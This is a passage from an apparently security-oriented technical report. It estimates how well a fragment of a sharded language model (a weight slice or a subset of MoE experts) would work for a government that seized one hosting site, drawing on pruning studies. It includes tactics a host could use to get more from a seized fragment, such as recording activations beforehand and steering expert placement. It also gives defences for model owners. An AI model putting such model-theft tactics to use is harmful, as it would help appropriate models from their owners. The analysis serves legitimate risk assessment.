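With 10% of the parameters, Qwen3-32B scored 370, Llama-3.1-8B 644 and Qwen3-14B 1,307.

The best half of Qwen3-32B, about 16 billion parameters, does slightly better than the intact Qwen3-1.7B and worse than the intact Qwen3-4B. The best quarter does worse than the intact Qwen3-0.6B, which anyone can download for free and run on a phone.

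A real slice would do worse still, for several reasons. The pruners chose which parts to keep, and they removed far fewer heads than hidden units. By their formula, halving Llama-3.1-8B costs it only about one head in six, whereas a half slice lacks every second head. They also refitted the outgoing weights of the units they kept. If X contains the values of all hidden units on some sample text, W their outgoing weights, and X_P the values of the kept units, the new weights are

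Ŵ = (X_Pᵀ X_P)⁻¹ X_Pᵀ X W

This is ordinary least squares, which makes the combined output of the kept units match the output of the whole block, XW, as closely as possible. A holder with just a slice can't do this, because XW includes the contributions of units at other sites. But a host that had recorded each block's input and total output while the full model was running could do the same refit after a seizure.

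Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bypass Back-Propagation*, pruned heads and hidden units without changing the remaining weights, which is closer to a holder's position. They used trial and error on 120,000 pieces of text to find the best parts to keep. LLaMA-2-7B scored 28 with 70% of its parameters, 40 with 60% and 65 with 50%. LLM-Pruner, an earlier method, scored 191 at 50% in the same test. Gao and colleagues don't give intact scores, but *GatePrune* reports about 4.9 for the intact 13-billion-parameter version. Gao and colleagues' best half of that version scored 52.

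Perplexities from different papers are hard to compare, however. Gao and colleagues tested on 128-token pieces of text, which give a model little context. In a separate measurement with 2,048 tokens, their halved LLaMA-2-7B scored 27.6 instead of 65.

Their accuracy figures are easier to interpret. The best half of Llama-3-8B they found averaged 41.4% on five multiple-choice tests. Guessing would give about 35%, since two of the tests have two options per question and the others usually have four. The intact Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version, averages about 71% on the same tests in Sok and colleagues' measurements, which used somewhat different prompts. By this comparison, the half had lost more than four fifths of the intact model's lead over guessing.

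Gao and colleagues also compared uneven pruning with removing the same fraction of every layer, which did clearly worse. When their method could vary the fraction by layer, it removed little from the first and last layers, whereas a slice takes the same fraction from every layer.

### Why performance collapses

Errors do the most damage when they start early. Sok and colleagues removed four of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, always keeping the first and last. Perplexity rose from 10.2 to 45.7 when they removed the latest layers and to 50,644 when they removed the earliest. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that after pruning, the remaining heads spread their attention much more evenly over the text, although the heads themselves were unchanged. They suspect that altered input from earlier layers caused this, but they didn't test it.

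Normalisation makes the problem harder to notice. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block, for example by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. In the earlier example with four hidden units, the correct stream after one block was (4, 3), and site A alone produced (5, −2). After rescaling, these become (1.13, 0.85) and (1.31, −0.53). The next block therefore receives a vector of normal size that points in the wrong direction, and processes it as usual. In a slice, every block adds less than it should while the embedding stays at full strength, so the stream carries too much of the original token and too little of what the layers computed about it.

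A model in this state can be confidently wrong. In Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues' comparison, some pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B had perplexities above a million, while guessing uniformly across the vocabulary would give about 128,000.

A model can also depend heavily on a few internal values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun and colleagues found a few values in the residual stream that were up to 100,000 times larger than the others. These values hardly change with the input, and they concentrate attention on particular tokens, such as the first one in the text. The models broke down when the researchers set these values to zero, but almost nothing changed when they replaced them with their averages.

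Mengxia Yu and colleagues, in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), traced massive activations to individual weights in early feed-forward blocks. Removing one of these super weights from a model with billions of weights raised its perplexity about a thousandfold. The super weights they describe are outgoing weights of hidden units, and Megatron's scheme places each hidden unit at exactly one site. If a model has a single super weight, only one site holds it. If it has three, in unrelated units, a half slice has a one in eight chance of containing all of them, and a quarter slice has a one in 64 chance.

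This could produce large differences between sites with equal shares, but it may be fixable. Massive activations are nearly constant, so a holder that knew their size and position could add them back as fixed numbers. Every chip receives these activations while the full model runs. No published study appears to have tried this on a slice.

### Does it help to multiply the partial sums?

If a slice produces about 1/N of each block's output, multiplying its partial sums by N could compensate for the missing part. Dropout, a common training technique, similarly switches off random units during training and scales up the rest. But dropout trains the model to work with missing units, usually about 10% of them, whereas a slice lacks 50% or more.

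In the example, site A's partial sum is (3, −3), and doubling it takes the stream from (2, 1) to (8, −5). Site B's partial sum is (−1, 5), and doubling it takes the same stream to (0, 11). The average of the two results is (4, 3), the correct answer. But doubling corrects only the average over all possible slices, and each site holds just one slice. Each site's own result is further from the correct answer than before, with site A's error growing from 5.1 to 8.9 and site B's from 4.2 to 8.9.

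Some simple mathematics shows when scaling helps. Let S be the full output of a block, and let Q be the sum of the squared lengths of the individual units' contributions. If a slice contains a random 1/N of a large number of units, the multiplier that brings its partial sum closest to S on average is

m = N|S|² / (|S|² + (N − 1)Q)

If the units' contributions all point in much the same direction, |S|² is far larger than Q and the best multiplier is close to N. If the contributions are unrelated, |S|² is about equal to Q and the best multiplier is 1, so the holder should use the partial sum unscaled. Even then, the expected squared error is (N − 1)/N of |S|², which is half for a half slice and seven eighths for an eighth. Multiplying by N instead would make that error N times larger.

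Real layers probably lie somewhere in between. A holder wouldn't need to know exactly where, because it could try different multipliers for each layer and keep the ones that give the lowest perplexity on ordinary text. This needs nothing from the other sites and takes very little compute, but it adjusts only a few dozen numbers and can't recover what the missing heads would have contributed.

Published tests of rescaling come from people pruning models, who are in a better position than someone holding only a slice. Sok and colleagues cite Liu and Liu (2026), who removed heads from later layers, where many heads are redundant, and found that rescaling helped. Sok and colleagues didn't rescale in their own tests, so that their results would reflect only the choice of heads. They also describe FLAP, a method that adds back the average output of the hidden units it removes. The holder can't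 calculate that average from a slice, but a host with recorded totals could subtract its own average partial sum from the average total to get it.

### What to expect from a half, a quarter and an eighth

No published experiment runs a true slice of a language model, so the estimates for slices here are extrapolations.

When models with 8 to 32 billion parameters are cut to half their parameters, the best methods for choosing and refitting that half give perplexities between 15 and 39, two to six times the intact score. An arbitrary half would lack more attention heads and would not be refitted. Randomly removing about half of GPT-2-XL's heads, with no other cuts, reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word by two thirds. A half slice would probably have a perplexity in the hundreds, or far higher if it lacked a super weight. It might complete common phrases and do slightly better than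 guessing on multiple-choice questions, but it would be useless for code or mathematics.

The best-chosen quarters of the same models score between 45 and 164, which is worse than a tiny intact model. An arbitrary quarter would likely score in the thousands and produce text with no sustained meaning.

Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues tested shares of 25% and 10%, and an eighth (12.5%) lies between them. At 10%, the parts they chose scored between 370 and 1,307, so an arbitrary eighth would almost certainly produce meaningless output.

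These estimates come from models far smaller than the one a multinational project would train, and larger models may lose less performance. At half the parameters, perplexity rose to 5.2 times the intact score in Qwen3-0.6B but only 2.0 times in Qwen3-32B. However, pruners chose which parts to remove, and larger models may give them more redundant parts to choose from. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed heads at random, perplexity rose to 2.4 times the intact score in Pythia-2.8B and 2.5 times in Pythia-6.9B. That suggests no benefit from size, though two models are too few to settle the question.

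## How well does an arbitrary set of experts work on its own?

Someone who holds a subset of the experts can run it by masking the missing experts in the router. The result is almost the same as the models pruning researchers make by removing experts at random. This comparison is closer than the one for weight slices, because a randomly pruned model keeps the whole trunk, and the holder also has the whole trunk under plain expert parallelism.

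### Random subsets of four models

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues ran this baseline on four models. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B each have 128 experts per layer and use eight per token. GLM-4.5-Air has the same numbers plus one shared expert per layer, which the researchers left in place. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. For each share, the researchers drew a random set of experts separately in every layer. They averaged the scores over three draws for the Qwen and GLM models and five for Mixtral.

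The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench has programming problems (268 in this test), and MBPP has easier programming problems. A dash marks a share that the researchers did not test.

| Model | Test | Full model | 75% held | 50% held | 25% held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | MATH-500 | 96.4 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
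| Qwen3-30B | LiveCodeBench | 60.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | MATH-500 | 97.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | LiveCodeBench | 66.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | MATH-500 | 97.9 | – | 27.1 | 1.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | LiveCodeBench | 65.3 | 22.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | GSM8K | 47.6 | 20.2 | 3.1 | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | MBPP | 59.3 | 40.3 | 7.7 | – |

With a random half of its experts, Qwen3-235B solved three of the 500 mathematics problems in each draw, while the intact model solved 488. With three quarters of their experts, both Qwen models failed every programming problem, and GLM-4.5-Air lost about two thirds of its programming score. With a quarter of the experts, no model solved more than 1.4% of the mathematics problems.

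Results can vary widely between random draws of experts. The standard error for GLM-4.5-Air with half of its experts implies that its best and worst draws differed by at least 20 percentage points in mathematics. For Mixtral with half of its experts, at least one of the five draws must have solved at least about 19% of the MBPP problems, although the average was 7.7%. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, drew six random subsets for each share of experts in two smaller models, and they warn that a single-draw baseline can mislead. In a multinational project, two countries with equal shares could therefore hold fragments of quite different quality, and neither could tell in advance which was better.

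### DeepSeek-V3 with up to half its experts missing

The most favourable evidence for a holder comes from Li and colleagues, who studied how many experts DeepSeek-V3 could lose to hardware failures. They masked the same expert numbers in all layers. In one version, they removed evenly spaced numbers, such as every second expert for a loss of one half. In the other, they removed the numbers the model used most on each test. The averages in the table cover ten tests, and all figures are percentages.

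| Share held | Average, evenly spaced loss | Average, busiest experts lost | GSM8K, evenly spaced loss | GSM8K, busiest experts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 63/64 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| 31/32 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| 15/16 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| 7/8 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| 3/4 | 64.1 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 31.8 |
| 1/2 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 11.1 |

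Li and colleagues conclude that the model can lose up to one thirty-second of its experts with little harm. This is little evidence of how well the model works for a holder who is missing far more of them. DeepSeek-V3 makes 464 expert choices per token, eight in each of 58 layers. About 15 of those choices need a substitute when one thirty-second of the experts are gone, compared with 232 when half are gone and 348 when three quarters are gone.

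The bottom row is more relevant. With every second expert missing, DeepSeek-V3 kept a surprisingly large share of its GSM8K score, more than four fifths. The Qwen models, also missing half their experts, kept almost nothing on harder problems. This suggests that an arbitrary half of the experts is sometimes useful.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Nine of the ten tests are multiple-choice, which pruning tends to damage less. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university knowledge, the score fell only from 84.5% to 79.1%. GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, but its problems are easy, and the intact model scored just 64.1% on them. The much smaller Qwen3-30B scored 89.6% on the same problems in another study, so Li and colleagues' setup probably didn't bring out DeepSeek-V3's full reasoning ability. They also tried only one fixed pattern rather than several random ones.

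The results for the busiest experts show how much the choice of half can matter, with a GSM8K score of 11.1% instead of 52.3%. A worse score may be possible, because Li and colleagues added up the use of each expert number over all layers. Expert 17 in one layer is unrelated to expert 17 in the next, so the "busiest" half included many experts that the model rarely used. An arbitrary half should resemble the evenly spaced half more than the busiest one, since a holder would have to be very unlucky to lack most of the busy experts in every layer.

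Finally, Li and colleagues didn't go below one half. Under Forethought's layout, only the US would have that much.

### How far down the ranking the router has to go

When an expert is missing, the masked router moves on to the next one in its ranking. If a layer has N experts and the holder has a random n of them, the k-th expert that the router can actually use is, on average, at place

k(N + 1) / (n + 1)

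in the full ranking. DeepSeek-V3 normally uses places 1 to 8 out of 256. With half of the experts, the router has to go down to about place 16, with a quarter to place 32, and with a sixteenth to place 121.

The model weights each expert's output by its score, so a token's top-ranked expert gets the largest weight and matters most. The chance that a holder has that expert equals the share of experts held, so a holder with a quarter of the experts lacks the top-ranked one for three tokens out of four in every layer.

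How much damage this does depends on how different the experts are from one another. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, measured this through the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token:

H = −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

where πᵢ is the probability that the router gives to expert i. If the router strongly favours a few experts, H is low. If it treats all E experts alike, H reaches its maximum of log₂ E. In Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, H averaged 2.23 bits out of a possible 3, which is about as spread out as an even choice among 4.7 of the eight experts. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer and four per token, it averaged 4.54 bits out of 5, or an even choice among 23 of the 32.

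Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trace this difference to a penalty that developers add during training to keep the load on the chips even. With fᵢ as the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and πᵢ now as that expert's average probability, the penalty is

L = λ E Σ fᵢ πᵢ

The penalty on uneven routing equals its weight, λ, when the router spreads tokens perfectly evenly, and rises to λE when every token goes to the same one of the E experts. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report that λ was 0.9 for gpt-oss-20b and about 0.001 for Mixtral.

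If the router rates many experts almost equally, replacing one with another should do little harm, and gpt-oss-20b does tolerate random losses fairly well. With a random 75% of its experts, it scored 78.5% on GSM8K, compared with 88.9% for the full model. Mixtral lost more than half of its GSM8K score with the same share of its experts in Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' test. The two models differ in many other ways, including size and training, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. gpt-oss-20b still did much worse on hard problems, with its score on the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, falling from 76.7% to 33.3%.

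This did not show up in perplexity, which fell from 126 to 41 when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed a random quarter of the experts. A fall in perplexity normally indicates a better model. They suggest that sending tokens to fewer experts helped the model predict individual words but disrupted its reasoning. A holder that used perplexity on ordinary text as a quick check of its fragment could therefore badly misjudge the fragment.

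A project that spreads experts over several countries has a strong reason to keep the load even, because a site with many busy experts would slow down all the others. If it used a heavy load-balancing penalty, its experts would become more interchangeable, and each site's subset would be more useful to a government that seized it. Balanced traffic alone doesn't make experts interchangeable. Mixtral's traffic looks fairly balanced overall, but only because different tokens go to different experts.

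### Experts that have no substitute

A Qwen3 model with three quarters of its experts fails every programming problem, even though it only has to go down to about place 11 in the ranking, instead of place 8, to find eight experts it can use. A likely reason is that a few of the missing experts have no substitute.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* calls these super experts. They are extremely rare and produce the massive activations on which normal attention depends. The paper reports three among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B, one in each of three consecutive early layers. Their largest output values were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert in the early layers exceeded 63.5.

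When the researchers switched off these three experts, the model's perplexity rose from 8.7 to 59.9. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, and its scores on AIME and a programming test fell to zero. Switching off three random experts changed almost nothing. The damaged model's answers began sensibly and then got stuck. One answer opened with a guess that the question came from a competition and a statement that it would reason step by step, then repeated the same passage over and over. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, also broke down without its ten super experts. One of its answers began in broken sentences and ended with the same word repeated. Removing ten random experts left R1's average score at 75.5%, compared with 75.6% for the intact model.

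The damage starts with the first token of a text. The router gives a super expert an exceptionally high score for that token, and the expert's output creates the massive activation that makes later attention heads attend to the token. Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B cut the attention to this token by around 90% in most layers. Using lower-ranked experts instead can't repair the loss, because ordinary experts don't produce the massive activation.

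The researchers also found the same three super experts in four versions of Qwen3-30B, from the base model to a later reasoning model, and with general, mathematical, legal and medical text. Other experts, in the final layers, also produce very large values, but removing three of those barely affected Qwen3-30B's perplexity.

A holder could probably tell whether it lacks a super expert. The router still scores absent experts, so the holder can run any text and look at the scores for the first token. If an absent expert in an early layer gets an overwhelming score, that expert is probably a super expert.

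The holder might even be able to replace the missing large value. In Qwen3-30B, the decisive weights of all three super experts feed the same entry of the residual stream, number 940. A holder with just one of the three would know which entry needs that value and could add it, trying different sizes until the output improved. The same repair might work for a slice, but it appears to be untested in both cases.

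### The odds of holding every super expert

If each layer's experts are divided at random, a site's chance of holding every super expert is the fraction of experts it holds raised to the power of the number of super experts. The same rule applied to super weights in a slice.

The table counts only the routed super experts in each model, because shared experts belong to the trunk and a holder normally has them anyway. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared, so only the other five can end up at different sites. Applying this calculation to all ten would give 1 in 1,024 for a half and about one in a million for a quarter.

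| Model | Routed super experts | Half held | Quarter held | Sixteenth held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | – |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 256 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The count for DeepSeek-R1 is less certain than the others. An expert is counted only if, among other conditions, its largest output is more than a tenth of the largest in the model. In R1, the top two experts had largest outputs of 616 and 536, while the tenth had 67, just above the cut-off of 61.6. Some of the ten may therefore matter much less than others.

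The layout could also greatly change the odds that one site holds every super expert. Suppose each site receives the same block of expert numbers in every layer. Qwen3-30B's super experts have the numbers 68, 92 and 82, so if four sites each took 32 consecutive numbers, the site with numbers 64 to 95 would hold all three. DeepSeek-R1's routed super experts have the numbers 24, 64, 64, 190 and 202, so with the same kind of division, no site with a quarter or even half of the experts would hold all five. The owners of a model could easily find its super experts and make sure that no single site has the full set, but they could also put the full set at one site by accident.

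### Do super experts explain the whole collapse?

Missing super experts may not be the only problem. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested three random draws of three quarters of Qwen3-30B's experts, and all three scored zero on programming problems, compared with 60.6% for the full model. Each draw had a (3/4)³, or 42%, chance of keeping all three super experts. If losing those experts were the only problem, a draw that kept them all should have scored close to the full model.

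This looks like evidence that ordinary experts matter too, but three draws are too few to tell. The probability that all three draws each lacked at least one super expert is 0.58³, or about 19%, so the zeros could be due to chance. Zeros at a half share are even less informative, because only one draw in eight would keep all three super experts.

The evidence is clearer for Mixtral, where losing ordinary experts causes much of the damage. Mixtral has a single super expert, and in the study of super experts, switching it off reduced the model's GSM8K score from 57.3% to 24.3%, which is 42% of the intact score. A draw of six of the eight experts in each layer keeps the super expert three times out of four. If only the super expert mattered, the average in Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' test would have been about 41%, but it was 20.2%. Losing the super expert could explain a score that low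 only if all five draws missed it, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. With four experts per layer, the score was 3.1%, far below what losing the super expert alone would produce.

Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so each handles a quarter of the tokens on average. In a model with 128 or 256 smaller experts, losing any single ordinary expert should matter less, and super experts might matter more by comparison.

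DeepSeek-V3 probably has the same super experts as R1, because the two share a base model and further training didn't move the super experts in the other models. All five of R1's routed super experts have even numbers. To test a half share of V3, Li and colleagues removed every even-numbered expert. If they counted from zero, as programmers usually do and as the study of super experts did, then V3 lost all five of its routed super experts and still kept most of its scores. If they counted from one, it lost none of them.

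If V3 lost all five super experts, its shared experts were enough to keep attention working, and a holder of a DeepSeek-type model doesn't need to worry much about losing super experts. If it lost none, the test happened to use a half that only one holder in 32 would get, and most holders would do worse. Counting from zero seems much more likely.

A shared expert might also explain why GLM-4.5-Air did better than the Qwen models, which have none. But nobody has reported where GLM's super experts are, and they could be routed experts, as they are in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has shared experts. Switching off that model's two super experts reduced its GSM8K score from 37.8% to 9.8%.

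### Short answers and long ones

Removing the same experts can lower a model's score slightly or almost to zero, depending on how much the model has to write. Without its three super experts and with its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B scored 76.1% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, down from 79.5% for the intact model. On GSM8K, where it has to write out a short calculation, its score fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. On MATH-500 with the reasoning mode on, its score fell to 1.4%.

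Long answers give errors more chances to accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that a fragment has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a mistake at each token and can't recover from one. It would then complete 82% of 200-token answers and 0.7% of 5,000-token answers. Answers that long are normal. The correct solutions that Markovic-Voronov and colleagues collected from Qwen3-30B averaged about 6,800 tokens in mathematics and 10,900 in programming, including the problem itself. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so their success rate doesn't fall this predictably with length, but a model stuck in a loop doesn't recover.

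This probably explains part of the gap between DeepSeek-V3's results and those of the Qwen models. Li and colleagues never asked V3 for answers thousands of tokens long. Someone holding half of a DeepSeek-type model might therefore be able to use it for questions with short answers, but its performance would drop far more on programming and research.

None of these studies tested a random share smaller than a quarter, and at a quarter the three models evaluated on MATH-500 had already lost nearly all their mathematical ability. If someone held a sixteenth of the experts in a model like DeepSeek-V3, each token would pass through half of them regardless of its content, and the holder would be extremely unlikely to have every routed super expert. Such a fragment would probably produce some text, because the attention and embeddings are intact, but nothing in the published results suggests that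 it could reason.

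## Can the holder get the results that expert pruning reports?

Choosing which experts to keep gives far better results than keeping the random subsets described so far. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half of the experts from two very large models, Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The table gives scores in percent.

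| Test | Qwen3-Coder, all experts | Qwen3-Coder, chosen half | Kimi-K2, all experts | Kimi-K2, chosen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| Calling software tools | 69.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 56.4 |
| Multiple choice | 75.0 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

Kimi-K2 did slightly better at fixing bugs with half of its experts removed, though a gain that small is probably noise. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept only a quarter of Qwen3-235B's experts and then adjusted their weights. The pruned model solved 94.7% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 97.6% for the full model.

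The expert-pruning results come from one particular half of the experts, which the researchers found by measuring the complete model, so they don't show that a government with an arbitrary half more or less has the model.

### How pruners choose experts

The obvious pruning method, keeping the experts that process the most tokens, can fail badly. When Lasby and colleagues kept the most-used three quarters of Kimi-K2's experts, the model fixed no bugs, and its score for writing code fell from 63.1% to 28.4%. Qwen3-Coder scored 1.0% on writing code with the most-used half of its experts.

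Lasby and colleagues' own method, REAP, scores each expert by how much it adds to the layer's output when the router picks it:

S_j = average of g_j(x) · |f_j(x)|, over the tokens x that use expert j

Here g_j(x) is the weight that the router gives to expert j, f_j(x) is the expert's output vector, and the bars denote that vector's length. The researchers remove the experts with the lowest scores. Because the average covers only tokens that use the expert, an expert that rarely runs can still score highly if it contributes a lot when it does.

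The score comes from a bound on the damage. If expert j is missing, the router promotes another expert i, with a weight no larger than g_j(x). The error from this substitution is then at most

g_j(x) · (|f_j(x)| + |f_i(x)|)

Expert i varies from token to token, so the pruner can't easily plan for it. But removing experts with a small g_j(x) · |f_j(x)| keeps the known part of the bound small.

EASY-EP prunes a model for one field using a few worked examples. Its score is similar, but it also weights each token based on how similar the layer's input and output are for that token.

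Both methods score experts one at a time, so they can keep two experts that do the same job. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues instead look for the best group. Their method, OptEP, has a switch z_e for every expert e in a layer, set to 1 if the expert stays and 0 if it goes. With a budget of s experts, the aim is to

minimise the average of |y(x) − ŷ(x; z)|², with Σ z_e = s

where y(x) is the output of the complete layer for token x and ŷ(x; z) is the output with only the chosen experts. (For Mixtral they used the plain distance instead of its square.)

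A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has three experts with outputs (6, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3), and a token gives each a weight of one third. The layer's output is (4, 1). REAP gives the experts scores of 2, 2 and 1, so pruning to two experts keeps experts 1 and 2. The layer then produces (6, 0), which is 2.2 away from the correct output. Keeping experts 1 and 3 would produce (3, 1.5), which is only 1.1 away. Expert 3 has the lowest score, but it is the only expert that contributes to the second component of the output.

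Trying every group is impossible in a large model because there are roughly 10³⁰ ways to choose 32 of 128 experts in a single layer. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues instead let the switches take any value between 0 and 1, adjust them gradually to reduce the error, and keep the experts with the highest values.

They then change the weights θ of the experts they kept, so that those experts make up for the missing ones:

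minimise the average of |y(x) − ŷ(x; θ′)|² + λ Σ |θ′ − θ|²

The second term keeps the new weights θ′ close to the old ones. The table compares the methods on Qwen3-235B, in tests by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues.

| Method | MATH-500, 25% held | LiveCodeBench, 37.5% held |
|---|---|---|
| Random experts | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Busiest experts | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| EASY-EP | 71.3 | 41.7 |
| REAP | 84.1 | 41.2 |
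| OptEP | 91.9 | 52.0 |
| OptEP, then adjusted weights | 94.7 | 56.2 |
| Full model | 97.6 | 66.7 |

Even the best methods lose some programming ability at these shares, and the loss also depends on how long the answers are. Lasby and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with its reasoning mode off. Half of its experts, chosen by REAP, scored 30.2% on LiveCodeBench, the same as the full model, while the busiest half scored 23.6%. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues let the same model reason at length before answering a different set of LiveCodeBench problems. The full model scored 60.6%, the REAP half 52.5%, and the busiest half 1.9%. Claims that pruning is nearly lossless therefore apply best to short answers.

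### Can the holder choose its experts?

The holder could use REAP to rank the experts at its site, but discarding any of them would only save some memory.

The holder also couldn't work out which of the other sites' experts it needs most. REAP requires the output of every expert on the tokens that use it, and OptEP's gradual search compares the outputs of all the experts in a layer for every token. The router's scores show roughly how often the full model would use each missing expert, but usage alone is a poor guide to importance.

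A host government might try to measure the model before seizing the site, while the full model is still running there. The measurements take little compute. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues ran their experiments on eight chips, using 63 solved mathematics problems that Qwen3-235B had written itself, a total of 524,288 tokens. For the largest models, Lasby and colleagues used 12,228 text samples of at most 16,384 tokens each.

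A ranking of experts by importance might also stay useful for a while as the model keeps training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked the experts of two models at successive points in their training, and the typical correlation between one ranking and the next was 0.99 in OLMoE and 0.92 in OpenMoE.

But even with a list of the best experts, the host would have to influence which site stores which experts, for example through the software that moves experts to balance the load. If it could do that, it might collect the most important experts without exceeding its agreed share, so the other owners would see nothing obviously wrong. They could protect themselves by running REAP on the model and spreading the highest-scoring experts evenly across sites, or by assigning experts to sites at random and keeping them there.

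### Can the holder repair what it has?

The final step of OptEP requires the output of the complete layer, so a holder could reproduce that step only with recordings made while the full model was running. For DeepSeek-V3, recordings of the input and output of every expert layer for 524,288 tokens would take about 870 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which fits on a single disk.

Repair does much less for a bad subset than for a good one, though. For the Qwen models and GLM-4.5-Air, adjusting the weights of well-chosen experts added at most 6.5 percentage points. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues warn that repair is unlikely to reverse a large loss caused by the choice of experts, and they didn't try it on random subsets. Repair helped most in Mixtral, but the repaired half still solved far fewer GSM8K problems than the full model.

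Another repair method replaces each missing expert with something much smaller. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MoNE*, used a single fixed vector, which they call a novice. When the router picks a missing expert, the layer adds that expert's novice instead of promoting the next expert in the ranking:

output = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) over the chosen experts that remain + Σ gᵢ(x) Nᵢ over the chosen experts that are missing

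The best choice for Nᵢ is the average output of expert i on sample text. The remaining error is how much the expert's output varies around that average, so Zhang and colleagues remove experts with low output variation and low router scores. Qwen2-57B lost only 0.14 points of average accuracy on nine tests when novices replaced 25% of its experts. They deliberately left out coding and mathematics tests, so this result provides little evidence about longer answers.

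As with FLAP's averages for hidden units, the holder can't calculate these averages from its fragment. But they take up little space. DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts, and a novice for each would have 7,168 numbers, for a total of 106 million numbers, or about 200 megabytes. A host could collect them before a seizure if the software at its site receives each expert's output separately. Some systems may add the outputs together before sending them back, which would make this harder.

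It's unclear how much novices would help a holder. Zhang and colleagues could pick the experts that a constant replaces well, but the holder would be missing an arbitrary set, including some whose output changes a lot from token to token. A holder with a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's experts would, on average, have to use constants for six of the eight expert outputs for each token. The layer's output would still depend on the token through the router's weights, but much more crudely than in the full model.

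Without any recordings, the holder can set every novice to zero, so that the layer leaves out the missing experts. This can work at least as well as letting the router promote another expert. Leaving out expert j causes an error of size g_j(x) · |f_j(x)|, and a promoted expert whose output points in an unrelated direction adds its own error to that. Promotion helps only when the promoted expert does something similar to the missing one. The holder could try both methods on ordinary text and compare the answers.

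| Method | What it requires | With the fragment alone | With recordings from before the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best experts | All of the experts | No | No, unless the host also influenced placement |
| Adjusting the held experts to match the full layer | Outputs of the complete layer | No | Yes |
| Replacing missing experts with their averages | Outputs of the missing experts | No | Probably |
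| Promoting other experts, or leaving gaps | The router and the held experts | Yes | Yes |

The holder can also train its fragment further on ordinary text, without targets from the full model, but that is a much bigger job than these repairs.

### Is a subset a specialist model?

Pruned models tend to do well only on the kind of task their experts were chosen for. Lasby and colleagues chose experts for coding tests by running the model on programming text. When they used C4, a general collection of web pages, instead, coding accuracy collapsed, and several of the pruned models couldn't write anything coherent. Choosing experts for coding can also lower scores on other tasks. With half its experts, chosen for coding, Qwen3-30B scored 54.1% on writing code, compared with 55.8% for the full model, but its multiple-choice average fell from 72.1% to 50.3%.

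A holder might get a model that is good at one subject, such as law or chemistry, even if it's bad at everything else. For this to happen, the experts for that subject would have to be at the same site.

Experts do specialise, but imperfectly. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* measured the importance of each hidden unit inside the experts by combining the unit's value on sample text, the weight that the router gave to its expert, and the length of its outgoing weights. It then selected the most important sixteenth of the units in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Across six models, the selected units overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of text from the same field, but by only 15–24% between samples from different fields.

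The important units for a field are concentrated in certain experts. In Qwen3-30B, about 16% of the experts contained 83% of the units that mattered to just one field. The router also sent these experts a share of tokens 26 percentage points higher for text from their field than for text from other fields. However, most experts serve several fields, and the routing difference was much smaller in some models, at less than four points in Qwen1.5.

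A random division between sites spreads these specialists evenly. Suppose 21 of Qwen3-30B's 128 experts per layer specialise in medicine. A site with 32 random experts per layer, a quarter of the total, would have about five of them. It would have two in some layers and eight in others, but over all 48 layers it would almost always have between 22% and 28% of the medical experts. The same would be true for mathematics and code, so the site would have roughly a quarter of every specialism and wouldn't be especially good at any of them.

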